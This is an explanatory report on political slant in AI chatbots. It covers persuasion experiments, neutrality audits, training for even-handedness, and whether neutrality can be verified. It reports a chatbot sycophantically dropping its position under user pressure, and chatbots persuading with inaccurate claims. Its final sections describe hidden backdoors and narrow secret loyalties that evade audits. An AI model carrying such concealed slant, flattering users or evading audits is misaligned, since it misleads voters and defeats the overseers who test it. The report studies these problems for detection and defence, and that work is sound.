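Neither the questionnaire study nor the Princeton audit made this comparison. The questionnaire study covered policies rather than candidates, and the Princeton audit's main findings are averages over many candidates and questions. Both focused mainly on party, so they do not show whether a chatbot treats a candidate differently when the user is undecided, or is of a particular age or religion.

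## Experiments on whether slanted answers change people's views

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers favour Lindqvist, but not whether reading them makes people like her more. To test that, researchers randomly assign people to slanted or fair chatbots and compare their views afterwards.

Most of these experiments test open persuasion, in which researchers instruct the chatbot to win people over and participants may know it. A voter who asks about Dorsey's housing record, however, wants information and has no particular reason to suspect the answer. Only a few experiments put the slant inside ordinary answers, and their results differ a good deal from those of the open persuasion experiments.

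### Chatbots told to persuade

The best-known experiment on candidates, by Lin and colleagues, appeared in Nature in December 2025. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 US citizens rated how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

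Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that chatbots shift voters' views by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of the shift remains a month later. For comparison, they estimate that political advertising moves vote choice by less than one percentage point. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who already supported that candidate.

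In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was over 10 points. Voters probably had firmer views of Trump than of psychedelics. If that explains the larger effect, slanted answers about candidates could move voters more in a mayoral race than in a presidential race.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to one of the paper's three studies, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

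Telling the model to support its arguments with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, so a chatbot would gain little persuasive power from its stored memories of users.

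When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a Llama model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but no more persuasion. A chatbot that selects true facts for one side may therefore persuade about as well as one that makes claims up. In the experiments Lin and colleagues ran in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones in all three countries.

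The persuasive advantage of using facts may not hold for newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how well seven models persuaded 19,145 people on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Telling models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least.

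Chen, Kalla and Le also compared chatbots with a campaign video, though only on the tuition issue. The chatbots raised support by 20 points and the video raised it by 13.5. Both effects were measured in a survey taken immediately afterwards, so they are weak evidence of how people would vote weeks later.

People can be persuaded without a long conversation, so a voter who reads only one AI answer could still be affected. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction.

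### Slant inside ordinary answers

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with models that had not been told to persuade. In it, 695 registered US voters exchanged five messages about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, while another 240 people wrote down their political thoughts instead. All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, whichever candidate the voter supported.

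At the start and end of the experiment, voters divided 100 points between the candidates. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead in the sample rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than the average because Potter and colleagues counted anyone above 50 as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a full vote for him. Compared with the writing group, a more informative baseline, people who talked to a chatbot moved 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden, depending on the model.

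Even that doesn't show that the slant was responsible, as Potter and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody talked to a neutral chatbot. They also measured views only immediately after the conversation, and they seem to have recruited the writing group separately, which makes the comparison weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine. In five of eight comparisons, the slanted model moved opinions significantly further in its direction than the neutral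 one did.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The slanted and neutral models used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. For example, the conservative model wrote about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model wrote about a more equal society.

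This is close to shading in that the slant was hidden and worked largely through emphasis. But Fisher and colleagues used an old model, slanted it heavily, and measured only immediate effects. Nearly half the participants in the budget task also asked the model for its opinion, which invites more open advice than asking about someone's record does.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment that separates the effect of explicit instructions from that of a model's existing slant. The experiment had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, it randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot for three minutes or to have no conversation. Some chatbots were instructed to argue one side. Others were told only to stay on the subject, and were chosen because they had given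 the most liberal or most conservative answers on that topic in earlier tests.

The instruction to argue a side added 10.6 percentage points to the effect. Without it, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had decided in advance on the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, and they could rule out an effect that large.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Biden experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. Potter and colleagues compared talking to a chatbot with writing alone, so their result includes any effect of having a political conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues compared liberal-leaning models with conservative-leaning ones, which removes any effect the models share. The difference in slant between their models may also have been small. Across all the models and topics they measured, only about 3%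 of positions were more conservative than the average strong Republican's, so some of the "conservative" models were probably not very conservative.

The result is reassuring about models' mild default leans but much less so about deliberate slanting, because a company or employee could add an instruction to slant answers, and instructions had a large effect.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that gave consistent facts about government spending but stressed either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. The researchers report a backfire effect, meaning that people moved away from the chatbot's side. But the experiment was small and exploratory, and 178 participants dropped out, which could have distorted the result.

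### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Researchers arranged all of these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built an assistant that 3,160 registered voters used for tasks they chose themselves. After four weeks of normal use, they gave some people's assistants a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant was to do this only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs.

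After eight weeks, the hidden instruction had moved views by 0.034 standard deviations. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that came to about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7). Some participants who had used the normal assistant then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

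The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

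The effect may also have faded between the conversation and the survey. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 when the researchers widened the window to a week. Velez and colleagues caution that who is in each group depends on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison doesn't prove that the effect faded.

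This experiment is a good test of an assistant that slips politics into other conversations. In shading, by contrast, the voter raises the subject and the whole answer can be slanted. A side experiment in the same study fits that case better. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

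That is probably the best available estimate of how a hidden slant affects people's views when they ask about the subject themselves. The effect is about half that of the open argument about UBI, though the subjects differ. The estimate also concerns social media rather than a candidate, and views of social media don't divide people by party the way an election does.

### Noticing the slant

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment with liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5, 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised it as biased. Recognising the bias made no measurable difference to how far their views moved. With fewer than 200 people in the slanted groups, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect.

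Users of the hidden UBI assistant rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for bias and intent to persuade than other users rated theirs. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this gives companies a commercial reason not to slant their assistants. The penalty might be smaller if only answers about a single candidate were slanted, since most users would never ask about that candidate.

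Warning people beforehand that a chatbot is biased reduces how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who read it wrote more and argued back more. A notice that AI models can be biased, without specifying a direction, had significantly less effect.

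However, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful in this experiment and argued for the consensus among economists, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. A general campaign telling voters that chatbots are against them would presumably weaken the effect of fair answers as well as slanted ones. Even with the warning, the remaining 72% of the effect was still large.

The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people from the influence of slanted answers is weak. Fisher and colleagues found smaller effects among some participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, but mainly among Democrats on one type of topic, and those participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Aldahoul and colleagues found no reliable difference in effects by familiarity with language models, trust in them or interest in politics.

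### How many votes this could move

How much slanted AI answers matter in an election depends on how many voters ask AI for information. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites two 2026 surveys with very different results. The Pew Research Center found that 8% of US adults had used AI for election information, while the civic group NCoC and the Carter Center found that 40% had. The wording of the question accounts for at least part of the gap. Both figures may exclude people who only read the AI summaries above search results, which 65% of Americans report seeing at least sometimes. Metaxa and Engler report that 13% of eligible voters in Britain used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election.

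Such conversations are a tiny part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because at that rate someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have about a 40% chance of having at least one about the election.

The following calculation is hypothetical. Suppose a million people vote in the race between Lindqvist and Dorsey, and one chatbot shades its answers in favour of Lindqvist. Then

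votes switched = voters × share using chatbots for election information × share of those who ask this chatbot about this race × share who switch because of the slant × share of the effect left on election day

With 20% using chatbots, 25% of them asking this one about the race, 2% of those switching, and 40% of the effect surviving, the result is

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 400

Each switch takes a vote from Dorsey and gives one to Lindqvist, so the margin changes by 800 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. That would decide only an extremely close race. The table changes one assumption at a time.

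| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for election information | 20% | 8% to 40% | 160 to 800 |
| Ask this chatbot about this race | 25% | 5% to 50% | 80 to 800 |
| Switch because of the slant | 2% | 0% to 10.6% | 0 to 2,120 |
| Effect left on election day | 40% | 33% to 100% | 330 to 1,000 |

The result depends most on the share of people who switch. The range for that share runs from the null result for models left to talk naturally to the 10.6 points added by instructing a model to argue a side. If the true share is zero, no votes switch, whatever the other assumptions are. With every assumption at the top of its range, 21,200 votes would switch and the margin would move by more than four percentage points.

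The top of that range is unlikely for a candidate, because it comes from opinions on policies, measured immediately after a conversation with a model that argued openly. Even the starting value of 2% is generous in one respect. It is based on the 2-point shifts in the Biden and Harris experiments, which were measured on a preference scale, and most people who move from 80 to 78 on that scale still vote the same way.

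The share of voters who ask about the race is a guess, since the surveys cover election information in general. It is probably lower in races where a larger share of readers would switch. Voters know little about the candidates in a small local race, so a slanted answer might sway more of those who read it, but fewer people would ask. Many more people would read answers about a presidential race, but most of them have already made up their minds.

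## Whether neutrality can be trained

Developers can try to train slant out of a model, but they first have to decide what a neutral answer would look like. People who ask for neutral chatbots mean at least five different things by "neutral", and meeting one of those standards can make a model fail another.

### Five norms and one question

Paired-query audits measure whether a chatbot treats opposing requests equally. Balanced presentation means covering the main arguments on each side in a single answer. A chatbot can also refuse to take sides and give no verdict of its own, or put accuracy first, whichever party the facts help. It can also describe each side "in ways that side would recognize and support", a standard that Anthropic sets for Claude and calls the Ideological Turing Test.

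The death penalty shows how these norms conflict. The table gives what each would require for two requests.

| Norm | "Should the US keep the death penalty?" | "Write an essay for abolishing it" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Any answer, if supporters and opponents get equally good ones | A persuasive essay, if the chatbot would write an equally persuasive one for keeping it |
| Balanced presentation | The main arguments for and against | An essay that also covers the case for keeping it |
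| Refusal to take sides | No verdict from the chatbot | An essay clearly presented as the user's argument, or no essay |
| Accuracy | The evidence on deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, even if it mostly helps one side | No false or inflated claims, even persuasive ones |
| Descriptions each side would accept | Each side's own reasons, in its own terms | The case that abolitionists themselves make |

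A chatbot that wrote a one-sided essay for each side would meet the standard of equal treatment but not that of balanced presentation. Accuracy can also conflict with fair description. Many supporters of the death penalty believe that some murderers deserve it, whether or not executions deter anyone. A chatbot that presented deterrence as their main argument, and then reported that the evidence for it is weak, could get every fact right and still describe a case those supporters wouldn't recognise as their own.

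### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that every possible answer takes a position. The midpoint between left and right is a political view, held by moderates. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral expresses values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone ranks first.

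They add that nobody could confirm neutrality if a chatbot achieved it. Judging it by its consequences would require knowing how answers affect politics in the long run, and judging it by intent would require knowing what the developers really wanted. There are also technical obstacles, because the training text and the people who rate answers have political leanings. A model that is neutral on average will also give slanted answers some of the time, since its answers are partly random.

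They answer their own argument by citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, offer related facts without answering the question, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as slanted. A company can make its system treat all users and topics alike, have it mirror each user's politics, or publish its known biases. The eighth approach is to have many chatbots with different leanings, so that people can choose among them.

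All of these approaches have drawbacks. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A chatbot that avoids a question about school funding by stating the current figure may seem to endorse that figure. Training a chatbot to mirror each user's views would mean deliberately training it to be sycophantic.

The approach that bears most directly on shading is treating everyone alike, which Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality and write as

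M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M(x | K) is the system's answer to request x given background information K, such as the user's location, and L is different background information. The paper also applies the idea to the subjects of questions, so a system should express much the same sentiment when asked how it feels about Trump as when asked about Obama.

The argument that neutrality is impossible is strong against any claim to have found the neutral answer on the death penalty, but much weaker against the aim of removing shading. A chatbot can treat Lindqvist and Dorsey alike by applying one standard to both, without finding the midpoint between left and right. People may dispute the standard, or whether the two records really match, but those disagreements are narrower.

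Balance can also extend to questions where few people want it. Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a topic on which they considered direct answers appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instead presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI train for it

Anthropic uses a method it calls character training. Its staff write descriptions of traits they want Claude to have, then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that come closest to those traits, which makes such answers more likely. One trait, written in Claude's voice, is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others are to explain different perspectives, withhold personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and respect traditional values as well as progressive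 ones.

Not all of the traits are consistent with Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation. In one, Claude disavows rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A model that interpreted this broadly would refuse to write persuasive political essays, but the evaluation includes requests for such essays and measures refusals. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and regularly revises the traits.

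Anthropic also puts its norms into Claude's system prompt. In the November 2025 version, it told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic calls this "not a foolproof method". Businesses that use Claude through the API don't have to follow these norms and can configure it to express their own perspectives.

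In 2026 Phan and colleagues tested the even-handedness instructions from the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. They measured how evenly a model frames opposing subjects (Sentiment Consistency) separately from how fully it helps with requests about them (Helpfulness Consistency). The instructions raised the first score and lowered the second at about the same rate, so on these measures they brought Claude no closer to satisfying both norms.

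OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, include the principle "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda. In OpenAI's summary, models should be objective by default but willing to explore any topic from any perspective.

In March 2026, OpenAI explained that a model may adapt its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but should depart from this default of objectivity only if a user or business customer explicitly asks. A user who merely sounds conservative should therefore get the same account of the death penalty as anyone else, unless they ask for the conservative case.

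OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave, which is usually up to three months ahead of how they actually behave, and leaves out the training methods. OpenAI concedes that no training can cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. When OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with a model's rankings based on the Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time. People largely supported the objectivity principle, but political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered.

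### OpenAI's own evaluation

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from its test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the main US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and two emotionally charged, one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

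The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view in ways that go beyond correcting facts, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- repeating and amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer;
- refusing political questions without a valid reason.

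It then gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI reports that the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, which would put them between 0.07 and 0.10. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. Biased answers usually gave uneven coverage, used amplified language, or presented an opinion as the model's own.

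OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. Most of the answers in those conversations were not about politics. If one in 200 was, the estimate would be consistent with signs of bias in up to 2% of political answers.

The drop between generations is encouraging, but training for neutrality may not have caused it. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o and o3 in many ways, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a GPT-5 trained without the objectivity work. Still, newer models don't automatically score better. o3 came out almost a year after GPT-4o and scored worse, so deliberate training is a plausible explanation.

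Another possibility is that GPT-5 became better at this particular test. OpenAI wrote that it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models, and the grader was also a GPT-5 model, which may have favoured answers like its own. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Brookings complains that OpenAI gave no way to reproduce the work and little detail about how it wrote the questions. The evaluation also left out web search, so it doesn't measure slant that comes from retrieved pages.

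### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post reported much less favorable results for a newer OpenAI model. Its reporters put political questions to six models through APIs, without personalization, and limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. They classified the arguments in each answer as left- or right-leaning. The table gives the shares from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

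| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in just one answer. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, which the social network Gab markets as built on Christian and conservative values, leaned left more often.

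The companies responded with statements of their aims that do not explain the numbers. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, Google said it builds Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally. OpenAI said ChatGPT is objective by default and that the company works to measure and reduce bias.

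The 30-word limit may explain some of the result. A model that normally gives its main point first and the opposing view in a later paragraph has to drop something to fit. But Gemini nearly always included both sides within the limit, so GPT-5.5 could have done so too. Asking the same questions without the limit would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

Whether Gemini's answers were always better is also debatable. When the reporters asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, namely that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a two-sided answer would be misleading. This objection doesn't apply to the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against.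 Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, and the disagreement is mainly about values.

### Slant as readers see it

The Post adapted its questions from research at Dartmouth and Stanford, as AInauten notes. Harrison (2025) describes that research in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. To measure slant, they showed ordinary people pairs of answers without naming the models and asked which way each answer leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans.

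On 18 of the 30 questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats did so too, though they perceived a smaller slant than Republicans. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was the largest, at four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second-largest, despite the company's public commitment to unbiased answers. In one example of what people reacted to, an Alibaba model called for abolishing the death penalty because life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

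Telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, and people trusted those answers more. When told to be neutral, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty about the death penalty and gave strong arguments from both sides.

Google did best and OpenAI worst in both this research and the Post's test a year later. The Post adapted the researchers' questions, so this is weaker confirmation than two independent tests. It still suggests that the difference between the two companies lasted through several generations of models and OpenAI's reported 30% improvement.

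Perceived slant comes closest to the norm that each side should accept the answer, and it has the same weakness, because people can perceive a correct answer as biased and a falsely balanced one as fair. Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea" and worries that cautious, balanced answers could favour the status quo. The 30 questions were mostly about values, so the results don't show how people would rate a plain statement of facts that embarrassed their own party.

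### Why rankings change with the test

Three models have taken several of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided left-leaning answers, Washington Post (lower is better) | 80% | 7% | 40% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test, run by Phan and colleagues | 90% | 91% | 53% |
| Sentiment Consistency, Phan and colleagues | 38% | 41% | 25% |
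| Neutrality under pressure, Vetto | 34% | 30% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini score almost the same on even-handedness but differ widely in the Post's test. In the even-handedness test, the user picks the side, so a model that argues well for either one will pass. The Post's reporters asked the models what to think about an issue, without assigning a side. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue for abolition when someone asks what the country should do.

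The low Sentiment Consistency scores come from a stricter comparison. Phan and colleagues make the same request about subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and have a grader look for the manipulation techniques on their list. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when they asked it to criticise Christianity. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws and movements, while stressing the diversity of Muslims. GPT-5.5 itself was the grader for these scores, and it evidently didn't grade its own answers leniently.

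Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whether models stay neutral through a long argument. An AI posing as a user with firm political views pressed each model over 26 to 30 messages, in 54 scenarios that Vetto ran three times each. Four AI judges applied up to 11 criteria to each conversation. Gemini covered competing policies in comparable depth in 85% of cases but kept its original position under pressure in only 4%. In one conversation, it first said that no answer about the Biden and Trump economies was universally accepted, but by the twelfth turn it was telling the user, a committed Democrat, "You are absolutely right."

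Grok performed best in Vetto's test but still named Flávio Bolsonaro when the simulated user demanded a single choice for Brazil's 2026 election. It also met the criteria more often with economically left-wing users (80%) than with right-wing ones (66%), while Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern. Each group had only 18 scenarios, so differences in the topics could explain part of these gaps. The four judges were unanimous on only 55% to 66% of verdicts, but they all ranked the models in the same order.

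Vetto tested the models without a system prompt, so its results may not carry over to the apps. Brookings gave the chatbots multiple-choice quizzes in the apps and found that Arya was the most conservative one it tested, yet Arya often leaned left in the Post's test. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. The form of the question could also account for much of the difference, since Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the quiz questions.

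### Training a model for consistency

A better test of whether training works is to train one copy of a model for neutrality and compare it with the original. Phan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's 14-billion-weight model, using about 1,000 training prompts.

For half of the prompts, they first generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on the topic as reference points. A grader placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning reference) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), with the highest reward at 3. The model could have earned that reward by hedging or refusing, so they multiplied it by a score for helpfulness:

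reward = balance score × helpfulness score

A useless answer therefore received no reward, however balanced it was. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on how fully the model helped.

Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than any of the leading models the researchers tested. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, which was not used in training, the score rose from 82% to 98%. The researchers also measured how highly the model values the lives of different groups of people by asking it to choose between outcomes affecting them. The trained model valued racial groups, religions and political orientations more equally than the original.

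This is the best evidence that developers can train a model to be more neutral, because the original model provides a baseline and the gains extended to new kinds of request. It is weaker evidence about new topics, because both Anthropic's requests and those of Phan and colleagues cover American political controversies, though Phan and colleagues stress that the wording differs substantially. The reference answers came from another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If its left-leaning examples were milder than its right-leaning ones, the trained model would have learned an off-centre midpoint.

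In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get neutral behaviour from slanted training data. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each example with its perspective. When they used the model, they gave it the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training.

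| Version of the model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% |
| Slanted examples, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted examples, labels shuffled | 49.4% |
| Slanted examples, correct labels | 64.8% |

Training with correct labels recovered nearly half of the neutrality lost to the slanted data. The version with shuffled labels rules out the extra text as the reason. But the original model still did best, so the method is useful mainly to a developer who can't get clean data. The 1,350 test pairs were new but covered the same broad topics as the training data, so this experiment doesn't test neutrality on unfamiliar topics either. A Claude model wrote the training answers and another graded the results, which may have inflated the gain.

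### An exception on one topic

A model that is balanced on average could still be slanted on one subject, unless its political behaviour always changes as a whole. Training on one subject does affect others to some extent. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning four models on six political topics and looking for the neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that changed most. It reports finding both general political neurons and neurons specific to a topic. A model with both kinds could plausibly learn a general habit of balance and still keep a slant on one subject.

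In the Post's test, Grok leaned left overall but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched Elon Musk's public views. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone deliberately adjusted Grok's output on certain topics. One short answer can't establish that, since posts on X or ordinary variation could also have produced it.

Better evidence of targeted intervention comes from July 2025. Brookings recounts that Grok told a user the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, and that Musk apologised for the answer and promised to "fix in the morning". The next day, a new version named low fertility rates instead. Brookings found that Grok had shifted to the right on one political quiz but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on another. Someone who saw only the second result would not have suspected that xAI had been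 changing Grok's political answers.

In the experiment with labelled data, Harris and colleagues' model was more even-handed under the unbiased label and more slanted under others, so its score depended on which label the testers used. A politician's name could change a model's answers in the same way, as it did in the experiments that trained models to disparage Joe Biden. Harris and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their method to preserve hidden failures.

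Whether neutrality training would remove an existing bias on one topic probably depends on where the bias came from. If a model is harsher on Dorsey because of one-sided press coverage, a general habit of applying the same standard to rival candidates might well help. If someone deliberately trained it to disparage Dorsey and treat everyone else fairly, it already answers fairly on other subjects, so further training on them is unlikely to change its answers about him.

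Researchers could test this by training a slant against one politician into a model, applying Phan and colleagues' method only to other topics, and then asking the model about that politician. Neither Phan and colleagues nor Harris and colleagues ran this experiment. If the slant disappeared, developers would have a defence against slants on subjects nobody thought to check.

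## Whether neutrality can be verified

A developer that has trained a model to be neutral still has to convince other people that the training worked. A good score on a paired-query audit is not enough, because the model may have a hidden exception for one politician, the system that voters use may differ from the one the auditor tested, and the developer may change the system after the audit.

### What a clean audit leaves open

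An auditor who finds unequal answers about Lindqvist and Dorsey in enough matched pairs has established shading, even if the chatbot is fair on other subjects. A clean result covers only the questions the auditor asked. If an auditor draws 3,000 questions at random from everything voters ask and finds no slanted answers, the true share of slanted answers could still be as high as 0.1% (the usual 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions). Questions about one mayoral race could make up less than 0.1% of the total, so the audit could miss the slant even if every answer about that race were slanted.

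Checking each name on the ballot is more efficient, but an exception can depend on more than a name. It might affect only answers about Dorsey's housing record, only answers in Spanish, or only answers to users who have said they rent. With 1,000 candidates, ten issues, five languages and ten kinds of user, there are 500,000 combinations to check. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits mostly missed a narrow loyalty to one politician, although detection improved when the auditors knew which politician to suspect.

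More testing would not help detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm can build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly. The paper's proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find even one application on which the backdoored model gives a different decision from the same model without the backdoor.

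For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a firm can plant a backdoor that even an inspector with the weights and the training data can't detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The firm uses the agreed data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from.

These theorems are limited evidence about political shading. They concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the stronger proofs cover much simpler models than the ones behind chatbots. They also assume that the inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur in ordinary use. Shading meant to sway voters has to affect answers to ordinary questions about Dorsey, so an auditor who asks about Dorsey will trigger it too. It may be hard in practice for the auditor to find out that Dorsey is the one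 to ask about, but no theorem rules it out.

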